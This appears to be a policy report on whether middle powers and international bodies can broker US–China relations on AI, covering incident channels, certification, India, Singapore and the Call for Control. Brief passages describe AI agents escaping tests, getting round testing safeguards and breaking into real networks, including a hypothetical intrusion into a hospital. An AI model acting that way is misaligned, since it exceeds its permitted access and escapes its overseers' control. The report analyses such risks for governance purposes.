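# Middle powers, international bodies and civil society as intermediaries between the United States and China in AI

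## The rivalry, and what a third party could do about it

The United States and China build most of the world's most capable artificial intelligence systems, and neither government trusts the other's account of what it is building. They already quarrel over Taiwan, trade and military power in the Pacific, and these disputes could intensify a contest over AI. An intermediary is a third party that may carry messages between such rivals, host their talks, advise them, check whether they keep their agreements or hold assets for them. The candidates in AI include neutral and non-aligned states, the European Union, India, the United Nations, scientists and civil society groups.

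In this report, the great powers are the United States and China, because they lead in frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Russia is a great power by several other measures but does not lead in frontier models. A middle power is a state that has significant diplomatic, economic or technical influence but does not lead in frontier AI. Scholars disagree about whether to define middle powers by their size and wealth or by their behaviour, such as a habit of working through international bodies. India, which has nuclear weapons and 1.4 billion people, is hard to classify by either standard.

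Neutrality is a legal or declared policy of staying out of other states' wars and military alliances. Switzerland has such a policy, and Austria wrote its own into constitutional law in 1955. Non-alignment is looser. A non-aligned state deals with all the great powers without joining any of their blocs, as India has long done, but it may still fight wars and take sides in particular disputes. Neither policy commits a state to even-handedness about technology. Austria, for example, applies the European Union's sanctions and export rules because it is a member.

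Escalation is a step-by-step worsening of the rivalry, through a faster AI race, economic retaliation, cyber operations or a military crisis. The earlier steps can lead to the last one even if nobody wants it.

### How the competition could escalate

Safety testing takes time, and a developer who fears that a rival will finish first has a reason to do less of it. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a simple mathematical model of this problem. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first, and its system then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Adding teams, or adding enmity between them, can raise the danger. Surprisingly, so can information, because teams that know how close the race is have more reason to neglect safety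 than teams that don't. A third party would therefore not necessarily help by making each side more transparent to the other.

Although it is only a model, it also implies that a team with a long and known lead can give up some of it for safety. President Trump has drawn nearly the opposite conclusion. In September 2026, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, he said the United States led China by a year or more and was "not going to be putting on brakes". Two months later, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), he told reporters that "Whoever wins SI wins", using the abbreviation for "super intelligence", his preferred name for AI.

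An accident could also look like an attack. Companies now build AI agents that carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision, and an agent can go where its operators never meant to send it. If an American company's agent broke out of a test and into a Chinese hospital's network, the defenders would see an intrusion from American servers, and the company might not notice for days. Officials in Beijing would have to guess whether it was a malfunction, a crime or an operation by the US military, and if they guessed wrong they might retaliate in kind. An incident channel, an agreed line by which governments tell each other about dangerous AI events, would give the American side a way to admit the accident quickly. An attacker could also claim that an intrusion was an accident, so the channel would work better if somebody could check the claim.

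Armed forces want AI because it is fast. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, said in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that China's army has sought to use AI to decide and act sooner than its adversaries. He argued that without clear limits on which decisions people must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations. If both sides do this, officials will have less time to call each other in a crisis. Liao also conceded that the field still lacks concrete scenarios of how an AI error would start, widen or prolong a war. The worry is reasonable, but so far it rests on general reasoning.

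Economic retaliation has already happened. Training and running AI takes chips and data centres, and the United States restricts the sale of its best chips to China. China dominates the supply of several minerals that electronics makers need. In 2025 it answered American tariffs with export controls on rare earths, according to CBS News. It had also banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, then suspended the ban. *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, in The Straits Times, reports that the suspension was due to end in late November 2026, and that China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures after Washington tightened its chip rules again on 16 November. The American chip controls also intensify the race. Global Times reported that Trump himself acknowledged that China will develop its own chips if America refuses to sell them.

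### What an intermediary can do

The possible jobs differ a good deal in how much the rivals must hand over.

- Host. A third party can offer a venue and contact without proposing any terms, which diplomats call good offices. American and Chinese officials used Geneva, in neutral Switzerland, for their AI talks of May 2024.
- Mediate. A mediator takes part in the talks, by passing on information, proposing terms or offering inducements. Algeria did so when Iran would not negotiate face to face with the United States over the American hostages in Tehran, and the two governments settled in January 1981.
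- Advise. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gathers scientists to assess the research on climate, and governments then approve the summary line by line.
- Verify. Verification is any process that lets one party judge whether another is keeping an agreed rule. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency measure nuclear material and compare it with what a state has declared.
- Hold shared assets. The same agency keeps a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, for member states whose normal supply fails. The equivalent in AI would be neutral compute, held by a third party so that rivals could share it or use it to check each other's claims.

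Who takes part in the talks also matters. Track 1 talks are between officials. In track 1.5, officials acting in a private capacity meet people from outside government, and in track 2 only outsiders take part. People on the unofficial tracks can suggest ideas that no minister could, but they cannot commit anyone to them.

### What Washington and Beijing have arranged directly

The two governments made their main arrangements on AI with each other. The record includes both published texts and remarks to reporters, and a government can let a spoken remark lapse more easily than a published statement.

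American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 for their governments' first talks devoted to AI. They issued no joint statement. In separate accounts, the Americans raised China's misuse of AI and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their industry. No second round followed before President Biden left office. When Biden met President Xi Jinping in Lima on 16 November 2024, though, the two leaders affirmed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. The commitment is narrow, and neither side proposed a way to verify it, but its existence is not in dispute because both governments included it in their written accounts.

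AI returned to the agenda when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, said afterwards that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI, the South China Morning Post reported. By July they planned to meet in September, before Xi's return visit, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). The article, which relayed a Reuters report, described this as the first such dialogue under Trump.

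Both sides published accounts of Xi's visit to Washington in September. The American account is a White House fact sheet of 26 September, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The passages quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) set up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November, and record an agreement to create a channel for incidents. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported the same substance in a few sentences in *Urgent* (2026), but kept the term "artificial intelligence". The White House said both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence", but the Chinese foreign ministry, quoted in Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, said only that it "respects the US side's wording". According to CBS News, the Chinese account also included an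 agreement to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between the two militaries.

Officials said more in public than they had put in writing, and their emphasis differed. Foreign Minister Wang Yi described a joint effort to prevent the misuse of AI (The New Indian Express, *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties*, 2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned on social media that dialogue must not drift towards global governance (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026).

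In the second week of November, the United States and China were still setting up the incident channel. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations, a New York-based association, that the two countries "are establishing" it, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), an account of his speech by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He also expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. If that happens, it would be a real step beyond alerting each other to incidents.

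### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. According to the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi urged closer coordination against AI safety risks and asked that AI always remain under human control. The account contains nothing about military decisions.

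That part comes from Bessent, who described it to CNBC the next day. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes two different versions from him. In one, the leaders agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". In the other, they agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The second wording permits a general to order an attack in which a swarm of drones then picks its own targets, but the first, read literally, forbids it.

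The White House issued its own fact sheet on the trip, *President Trump Brings Home Billions in Economic Growth and Strengthens America’s Security* (2026), on 20 November. The following week, VOA reported that the military understanding did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. China's silence about it is weak evidence that Xi agreed to nothing, because the Chinese account also left out rare earths, chip controls and the trade truce, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). Still, the Shenzhen understanding, which would cover far more than the Lima statement, is supported only by one minister's interview, while both governments backed the Lima statement in published text.

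It is hard to tell from public reports whether the dialogue promised by November took place. The Korea Times had interpreted the promise as referring to the leaders' own meeting in Shenzhen, and Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that Bessent said before travelling that the two sides would advance the dialogue there. There seems to be no public report of a separate session with its own delegations, so either the summit counted as the exchange or the exchange was delayed.

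The two leaders' next occasion to address AI is the G20 summit of large economies in Miami, which had not yet taken place as of early December. It is scheduled for 14–15 December, according to *US does not invite IMF, World Bank heads to G20 summit* (2026). The American hosts have made AI one of three main themes, according to NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda*, though Stan reports that Washington has also asked the G20 not to govern the technology.

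It is still unclear which incidents would trigger the channel or what each side would have to tell the other, as Berkowitz (2026) observed in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* when the White House announced the channel. Stan writes that the United States had earlier proposed alerts for incidents that count as national security threats, but the September fact sheet contains no definition, so a malfunction inside a private company might or might not qualify. The Shenzhen understanding also does not specify what makes an operation "major", how much human involvement is enough, or how either side would check compliance, as Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

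### Three views of the outsider's role

Outsiders could help to fill some of these gaps. For example, scientists from several countries could draft a scale of AI incidents, and a neutral state could host talks on it. Opinion divides roughly three ways on whether the great powers would accept such help.

Some think middle powers can act as brokers, because a government on speaking terms with both Washington and Beijing can carry a proposal that neither would accept from the other, even if it has little power of its own. Others find this too modest and argue that middle powers should act as a bloc, pooling their markets, talent and place in the supply chain until the great powers have to bargain with them. Sceptics answer that only Washington and Beijing can settle the matter, since they control the leading models and most of the compute. Events in 2026 partly support the sceptics, since the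 dialogue and the channel came out of leaders' summits and talks between the two governments.

Much of the disagreement over third parties is about questions that researchers can investigate. One is whether a mediator must be impartial, since a bloc that presses both great powers for concessions hardly is. Another is whether neutral and non-aligned states influenced the superpowers during the Cold War, a precedent brokers like to cite, or merely hosted their meetings. It is also unclear whether unofficial talks change what governments do or only keep experts in touch, and whether Washington and Beijing would listen to the same scientists. The hardest disputes are over whether an outsider could check what a rival is training without stealing it, and whether either great power would let a third country hold enough compute to matter.

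## The view that states in between can act as brokers

Suppose American officials told Beijing that a new model had passed its safety tests and that the armed forces would not use it. Chinese officials would have little reason to believe them and few ways to check. A broker that both governments trusted might be able to vouch for these claims.

In *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026), Ha-Chi Tran of the London School of Economics develops this intuition into a theory. She looks for brokers among what she calls technological swing states, which have technical skill and working ties to both great powers but cannot impose rules on either. Her category differs from "middle power", which writers on AI governance tend to use for the most advanced economies outside the United States and China, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026). An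 advanced economy need not have any particular standing in Beijing.

### How opaque AI could create work for a broker

Tran first argues that opacity is a lasting feature of large language models. Such a model consists of hundreds of billions of learned numbers or more, and a person who has all of them may still be unable to tell why the model gave a particular answer. Researchers can try to explain an output after the fact by building a simpler model that imitates the large one, or by estimating how much each part of the input contributed. But the simpler model leaves things out, and two methods can give contradictory explanations of the same output.

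Companies and governments also have reasons to limit disclosure. A company that publishes its designs helps its competitors, and governments increasingly treat a model's weights as something a foreign state could steal. Tran finds the same pressure even in the European Union. Early drafts of the AI Act required makers of high-risk systems to explain a good deal about them, but the final law, she writes, permits disclosure only when "strictly necessary" and does not define the phrase.

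If people cannot understand a model, they have to rely on procedures around it, such as tests, audits, certificates and incident reports. Tran compares this to medicine. Regulators approve drugs without fully understanding how they work, because manufacturers must run clinical trials in phases and monitoring for harm continues after the drug goes on sale. Authority therefore moves from the engineers who built the system to the institutions that decide what counts as a pass.

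Finally, she applies this argument to diplomacy. Washington and Beijing cannot credibly verify each other's AI capabilities or commitments, so they need a third party's procedures. A technically capable state with trusted institutions and ties to both could certify systems and translate between the two sets of rules. It would gain more influence than its size would suggest, because each great power would need a service that its rival could not credibly provide.

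Each step is plausible, but the meaning of "opacity" changes from developers being unable to explain their own model's behaviour to a rival government being unable to see what the developers have. The company's engineers already know most of what Chinese officials would want to know about an American model, such as how much compute went into it, how well it can attack a network and which agencies have access. Keeping this information from a rival is ordinary secrecy, and it would continue even if researchers could explain every output.

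This matters because a broker has no special insight into why models behave as they do. An auditor from Singapore could help with the secrecy, but only if the company gave her access. Drug regulators can insist on seeing trial data because a manufacturer cannot sell the drug without their approval. No comparable law requires an American company to open its models to Singapore to reassure Beijing. Tran makes a good case that the rivals need tests, but she says much less about why they would let a middle power run them.

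### Three strategies and three countries

Tran describes three ways in which a state can use a position between the great powers, and illustrates each with one Asian country.

South Korea delays and hedges because it would lose a great deal by siding outright with either the United States or China. By Tran's figures, it makes more than 60% of the world's memory chips and sent over half of its chip exports to China in 2024, but it is also a military ally of the United States. Waiting also lets the government decide when it knows more. After Washington restricted sales of chipmaking equipment to China in 2022, Seoul obtained waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep supplying their Chinese factories with American machines without applying for a licence each time.

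South Korea bargained shrewdly, but it did so for itself and carried no assurances between Washington and Beijing. Washington could also withdraw what South Korea had gained. Tran notes that the Trump administration signalled in mid-2025 that it might cancel the waivers. In August 2025, the Commerce Department announced the end of the standing exemptions. Tran also counts South Korea's favoured place in a Biden-era scheme for rationing AI chips as a gain, but the department had already abandoned that scheme in May.

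Singapore follows a strategy of selective alignment, working with different partners on different tasks so that cooperation with one does not commit it to a bloc. Tran thinks Singapore can do this more easily than South Korea because its strengths are in data centres, undersea cables, cybersecurity and rule-writing, and a partnership on standards is much easier to leave than a chip factory. Singapore's main instrument is the Model AI Governance Framework of 2019, a voluntary guide for companies. Singapore designs its certificates and audits to fit the ethical principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, the technical standards of the International Organization for Standardization, and the data rules of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states. These certificates and audits let a company show that it runs its AI responsibly without revealing how the AI works.

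However, this is incomplete evidence of brokerage between the great powers, because none of those three sets of rules is Chinese and China belongs to only one of the three bodies, the standards organisation. Tran shows that Singapore can make its rules fit those of several partners, which is useful experience, but she gives no example of a certificate that Chinese regulators accept in place of their own checks.

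India tries to change what the talks are about, which Tran calls normative intermediation. Where governments disagree on which principles should guide AI, India offers a phrase that many of them can support, such as "AI for All". If enough countries adopt it, the great powers have to use it too or look indifferent. Tran's main example is the 2023 G20 summit in New Delhi, where India used its position as chair to shift attention from security towards development and inclusion. She argues that later negotiations on AI adopted this language. They may well have, but India was not the only country asking for it. China sponsored a United Nations resolution in 2024 on helping developing countries build AI capacity, so it is hard to tell how much of the change India caused.

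A comparison of three countries can show that a strategy exists and describe in detail how a government used it. It can also correct the assumption that smaller states merely choose a side. But Tran studies only one country for each strategy, so if Singapore does better than South Korea, the reason could be its strategy, size, location or lack of an alliance with the United States. She also includes no state that tried to broker and failed, so her study can't show how often brokerage works. Tran acknowledges much of this. She calls her cases selective, says she does not offer a full causal theory, and regrets leaving out the European Union, Brazil, Indonesia and the United Arab Emirates.

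She also studies a rather broad outcome, influence, and a state can gain a lot of influence over AI rules without making the United States and China trust each other more. None of her three cases includes a decision by one great power to relax a restriction or accept a claim because a third state had vouched for its rival, which would be the most relevant evidence.

### India between Washington and Beijing

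Under its Cold War policy of non-alignment, India pressed both superpowers to disarm. It now follows an updated form of that policy, which it calls strategic autonomy. India buys Russian weapons, holds naval exercises with the United States and, like China, belongs to BRICS, a group of large emerging economies.

India can also be a skilful host. At the 2023 G20 summit, which Xi Jinping skipped, Indian diplomats got the United States, Russia and China to accept a single text on the war in Ukraine, although many observers had expected none. Supporters of India as a broker in AI can reasonably cite this success.

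The AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, in February 2026, was India's largest attempt at the role. About 118 countries took part, according to The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026). India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published the declaration with a final list of 92 endorsers: 90 states, the European Union and a United Nations fund for agriculture. Early press reports gave lower totals, such as the 86 countries and two organisations in Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026), presumably because more governments signed later. The endorsers include the United States and China, Russia and Ukraine, and Iran and Israel.

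Getting both great powers to sign the same declaration was an achievement of sorts, since the United States had refused to sign the statement from the previous summit, in Paris. But agreeing required little of them, because the declaration contains no binding commitment. Its signatories "take note of" a charter on wider access to AI, which they describe as voluntary and non-binding. They treat a network of scientific institutions, a library of successful AI projects and some principles on energy use in a similar way. On security, they recognise the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures". The text does not cover military AI, warning other governments of an incident, or independent tests of frontier models.

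The item closest to Tran's theory is the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practices for making AI trustworthy. It might be useful to an inspector, but the declaration doesn't appoint one. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that many people had hoped the summit would give middle powers a credible way to shape AI, but calls the week "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments".

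India's information technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told reporters that Prime Minister Narendra Modi's vision of AI "has been accepted by the world" (reported in Millennium Post's *AI for All*). India also presents itself as a voice for developing countries, with some justification. As chair of the G20, it secured a permanent seat for the African Union, and the New Delhi declaration gives prominence to affordable access to AI, which many poorer states want. But only 12 of Africa's 54 states endorsed the declaration, and Nigeria and South Africa did not. China competes for the same role through its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization.

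Speaking for developing countries is also different from mediating between Washington and Beijing. A country that speaks for them wants something on their behalf, in this case cheaper chips and models, so both great powers would be right to see it as a party with demands. This needn't disqualify India as a mediator, but its support among poorer states is not evidence that either great power trusts it.

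The greater difficulty is that India has much closer ties to the United States than to China. Tran lists a programme with Washington on critical technologies, another on defence innovation, and the Quad, in which India works with the United States, Japan and Australia. She thinks these links strengthen India's position and leave its autonomy intact. Beijing is unlikely to agree, since Chinese officials have long described the Quad as an attempt to contain their country. India has since moved closer to the United States. *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), an opinion article in the Indian newspaper The Tribune, points out that India belongs to Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on technology and supply chains, and has stayed out of China's AI organisation.

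India and China also dispute their Himalayan border. In June 2020 their soldiers fought hand to hand in the Galwan Valley, and 20 Indians and at least four Chinese died. India responded by banning TikTok and dozens of other Chinese apps. The two governments do talk. They agreed on new patrol arrangements in 2024, and India hosted China and the other BRICS members in Delhi in 2026, but they have not settled the border.

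Chinese officials seem very unlikely to accept an Indian certificate for an American model under these conditions, though they might still accept an Indian venue or draft. Alex Capri (2026) is cautious even about India's place among the middle powers, writing in *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* that its influence "remains to be seen".

### Singapore's word, under strain

Singapore probably fits Tran's description of a trusted certifier better than any other state. It has no border with China and no defence treaty obliging it to fight for the United States. In 2025 it brought together scientists from both countries and elsewhere to agree on AI safety research priorities, which they published as the Singapore Consensus. In November 2026 the United States in effect tested Singapore's reputation.

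The US Commerce Department's new chip rules of 16 November target a loophole that let Chinese companies legally rent computing time in Southeast Asian data centres on chips they were barred from buying. Exporters will need a licence to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, starting 90 days after the rule's formal publication, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*. The department said the five countries present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning that chips might end up serving customers Washington wants to exclude.

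Singapore's government replied that it was a "trusted international business hub" with a strong rule of law (Ang 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*). Prime Minister Lawrence Wong went further in an interview the next day. He offered to help American officials check how companies in Singapore use their chips, but said Singapore was "not here to implement or enforce the export controls of other countries" (CNA, *Singapore prepared to facilitate US checks on how advanced chips are deployed*). He also supported a Chinese proposal to make 2027 a year of AI cooperation between China and ASEAN. By 18 November, Singapore and Washington had agreed to follow up on arrangements for "trusted access" to American technology (CNA 2026, *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements*).

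Wong was doing what Tran's theory predicts, offering transparency to one great power while planning projects with the other. The American response is less encouraging for her theory. Wong said that his government knows exactly how data centres in Singapore use these chips, but Washington has not been content with that. The Straits Times' *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* reports that officials of the US Bureau of Industry and Security carried out their own inspection at Megaspeed, a data centre company based in Singapore, in June 2025. Local authorities had begun investigating several companies, including Megaspeed, four months earlier. Singapore helped the Americans gain access, but they still imposed the licences in 2026.

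The exemptions follow the same pattern, since a company headquartered in the United States can avoid the licence requirement if it reports certain information. "So two companies in the same building in Singapore could face quite different rules," the economist Ramkishen Rajan said in The Business Times' *US chip curbs could give American data centre operators an edge*. Singapore's regulators oversee both companies, but Washington seems to trust the American one because its parent is within easy reach of American courts.

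The rule is only limited evidence against Singapore as a broker. It concerns the location and use of chips, and Singapore might be better at judging a model's safety tests than at checking chip shipments. The rule also does not prove that Singapore's supervision failed. According to 2025 figures in The Straits Times, Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue from chip sales, but only 1% of the chips operate there. Most go straight to other countries, where Singapore's inspectors cannot monitor them.

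Still, the episode shows how one rival's demands can damage a broker's standing with the other. Once the rule takes effect, data centres in Singapore will have to audit their customers' ownership for hidden Chinese parent companies. This is the kind of skilled, trustworthy auditing that Tran has in mind, but it will mainly benefit the Americans, and its main targets will be Chinese companies. Beijing could reasonably start to doubt Singapore's neutrality. Wong's refusal to enforce foreign export controls looks like an attempt to prevent that.

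### Does a need for certification make a middle power acceptable?

In Tran's theory, rivals that cannot check each other's claims need a certifier, and a state connected to both can become one. This assumes that rivals who need a certifier will accept one, but people often need a service and still reject every available provider. For a middle power's certificate to reassure Beijing about an American model, at least four conditions would have to be met. The American company and its government would have to give the certifier real access. They would have to trust its staff not to leak what they saw or lose it to hackers. Beijing would have to believe that the certifier would report a failure even under pressure from Washington. And both governments would have to prefer this arrangement to checking each other directly, spying, or accepting the uncertainty.

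Pressure is a serious problem because many of the states that could act as brokers depend on the United States or China. A state that needs American licences to equip its data centres, for example, would find it awkward to report that an American company had lied. Capri wants middle powers to build shared systems for evaluating AI, but he concedes that most rely heavily on American companies for critical infrastructure, and that old alliances and mistrust of Beijing will draw them towards Silicon Valley first.

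Being a swing state also conflicts with being an auditor. In Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states*, the investor Anirudh Suri is blunter than Tran about where a swing state's power comes from. He thinks middle powers should pool their resources until they can credibly threaten to switch suppliers, which would force the great powers to offer better terms. That threat works because nobody is sure what the state will do next, whereas an auditor's certificates are worth having only if everyone trusts it to apply the same standard next year, whoever has offered it a better deal. Tran treats flexibility and credibility as if they supported each other, which they may not, although a government might manage both by putting its testing body beyond the reach of its trade negotiators.

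The two governments, meanwhile, are trying to do without a certifier. The exchange of testing practices that Bessent expects would be direct, and he said that the new dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). There is a precedent in the 1987 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy their intermediate-range missiles. The two had at least as much reason to doubt each other, and each sent its own inspectors to the other's bases instead of relying on a neutral state. A need for verification can therefore lead to direct inspection as easily as to a broker.

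Direct exchange also has limits. If American officials explain how they test a model for dangerous skills, their Chinese counterparts learn the method but not whether a particular model passed. Neither government has announced any plan to let the other's inspectors examine its frontier models, and each would have obvious reasons to refuse. Each might find it easier to admit inspectors from a third party. No middle power seems to have made a concrete offer to do this, with named staff, a test procedure and a plan for protecting secrets, so the great powers cannot be said to have rejected the idea.

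Middle powers can more easily offer work that requires no access to secrets. The Tribune urges India to help define an AI "incident" and a "capability threshold" before Washington and Beijing settle the terms between themselves. Officials in both capitals could judge a draft definition by reading it, without having to trust the country that wrote it. India and Singapore have both shown they can get Americans and Chinese to put their names to the same document. A useful definition would require more of signatories than the New Delhi text did. For example, it would have to state whether a company must tell its government when an agent escapes from a test, and how many hours the government then has to call the other side.

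## The view that middle powers should act as a bloc

Supporters of a bloc think that a group of middle powers could make American and Chinese companies report AI incidents. India or Singapore could write a good definition of an incident, but neither could make those companies report one on its own. At Davos in January 2026, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, urged middle powers to work together so that stronger powers could not coerce them one at a time. *With China and the US locked in an AI race*, an opinion article in Mint, applies the idea to AI safety. Washington and Beijing can each cite the other's speed as a reason not to slow down, so middle powers that wait for either to show restraint may wait a very long time.

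Middle powers would have more influence over AI developers as a bloc because together they make up a larger market. If Norway alone barred AI models that had not passed an independent safety test, a developer would lose few customers and might simply stop selling there. The developer would probably run the test if thirty countries required it, and the results would be just as informative to people in the United States and China. Companies often find it cheaper to follow a large market's strict rule everywhere, which the legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the Brussels effect. A bloc could therefore get results without the trust of either great power, which a broker cannot. But its members would have to stay united when Washington or Beijing offered one of them a better deal.

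### What a bloc could withhold or offer

Market access is probably the strongest lever, because governments can ban products or decline to buy them. *Middle power AI agency* (2026), from the American think tank Brookings, puts public purchasing in the EU at roughly €2 trillion a year. That is about 200 times the public money on offer for the EU's planned AI "gigafactories", which are very large computing centres. A health ministry could use money it would have spent anyway to buy only from suppliers that meet its safety conditions.

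Middle powers also make things that the chip industry cannot do without. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) calls this position a "geopolitical bargaining chip". South Korea makes most of the fast memory that AI processors need, and Japan supplies wafers and chemicals. If all three stopped exporting, American chip designers could not replace them for years. But the Dutch government is not entirely free to decide where ASML sells its machines. As Brookings notes, American rules apply to some foreign equipment made with American technology, and so far the Dutch have used their export controls mainly as Washington wanted, to keep the best machines out of China.

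Electricity has become more valuable as Americans turn against data centres. Local opposition blocked or delayed some 75 projects worth $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*. A country with spare electricity can offer an alternative site. The United Arab Emirates used its energy and capital to become the first foreign partner in Stargate, an American data centre venture, and gained access to advanced models in return. It bargained alone and for itself. In a bloc, it would have to use some of that influence to secure safety conditions and accept less of what it wanted.

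Other middle powers have capital too. Norway's sovereign wealth fund is worth around $2 trillion and owns shares in most of the large American technology companies, but it is hard to use as leverage because its mandate is to earn a return and other investors would buy whatever it sold. Talent is even harder to use, because researchers can move abroad and foreign buyers can acquire companies. Google bought the British laboratory DeepMind in 2014 for over $500 million, a sale that Chatham House now considers a major strategic loss for the United Kingdom.

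Finally, middle powers can use their votes in the UN General Assembly. Each state has one vote there and neither great power has a veto, so a majority can open treaty talks over American or Chinese objections. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, suggested in September 2026 that the UN consider a framework convention on AI safeguards, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). Such a convention sets out general aims and leaves specific duties to later agreements, as the UN's climate convention did. A majority could write this treaty, but it could not make the United States or China join.

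### The Call for Control

The nearest thing to a bloc so far is the group of leaders behind *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), a short statement dated 21 September. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched it as the UN General Assembly gathered in New York. The group came together quickly. Støre said Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, replied to his message within ten minutes to say Canada was in, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου*.

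The statement cites recent cases in which AI systems got round testing safeguards and broke into real computer systems. It then makes three demands:

1. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, with enough access for qualified evaluators to judge the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
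3. UN members should build on existing mechanisms and explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds.

The list on the Finnish president's website, dated 21 September, has 22 names from the European Commission and 20 countries: Norway, Finland, Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Singapore, Spain, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, which may be why some reports count 21 countries. The United States, China, France and India are not on the list. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* adds that Britain, Japan and South Korea did not sign either, and cautions that a government may decline to sign without opposing the idea. Other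 leaders can still join.

These absences matter more than the total. The signatories include the Netherlands, which has ASML, and Germany, which supplies the mirrors for ASML's machines, but not Japan, which supplies chip materials, or South Korea, which makes memory chips. Britain, which has a leading government institute for testing AI, and France, which has Mistral, Europe's best-known model developer, are also missing. The signatories have substantial market power and a fair number of UN votes, but they control only part of the chip supply chain.

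They also have not threatened to use what they do control. The text is not binding, creates no agency and sets no thresholds, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). It also does not openly ask anyone to slow down, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. It calls for "mandatory" tests without specifying whose law would require them or what would happen to a company that refused. It is in effect a petition, though one from Germany's chancellor and the head of the European Commission carries some weight.

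Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, thinks the leaders are focusing on the wrong solution. He argues in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a global agreement would take years, while the EU and the United States could already enforce existing laws on AI and hacking and hold developers liable. He has a point about the EU, whose Commission signed an appeal for mandatory testing although it has legal powers of its own. But only an agreement that includes China would help with a laboratory in Shanghai that does no business in Europe.

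The United States and China reacted differently. Trump told the General Assembly that Washington would oppose any "globalist scheme of control". China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said at the Security Council that the UN had an important role, and he called for a "consensus-based global governance framework", The Irish Times reports. Beijing seems more open than Washington to the third demand. But requiring consensus would also let China veto the framework's contents, and a test regime that China could block would not reassure many Americans.

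### France's separate declaration

President Emmanuel Macron held his own meeting on 9 November, partly by video, with about 50 participants. It produced a second declaration, the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), which credits the Call for Control with helping to prepare for it. Unlike the first, this declaration has companies among its signatories. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, none of which is Chinese, according to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

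The commitments are more specific than September's. The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models, a public repository for non-sensitive test results, and better early warning of serious incidents, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026). Developers agreed to let qualified independent experts examine their models and to build in ways to shut them down. Governments agreed to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including cross-border harm. But the French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked enforcement power.

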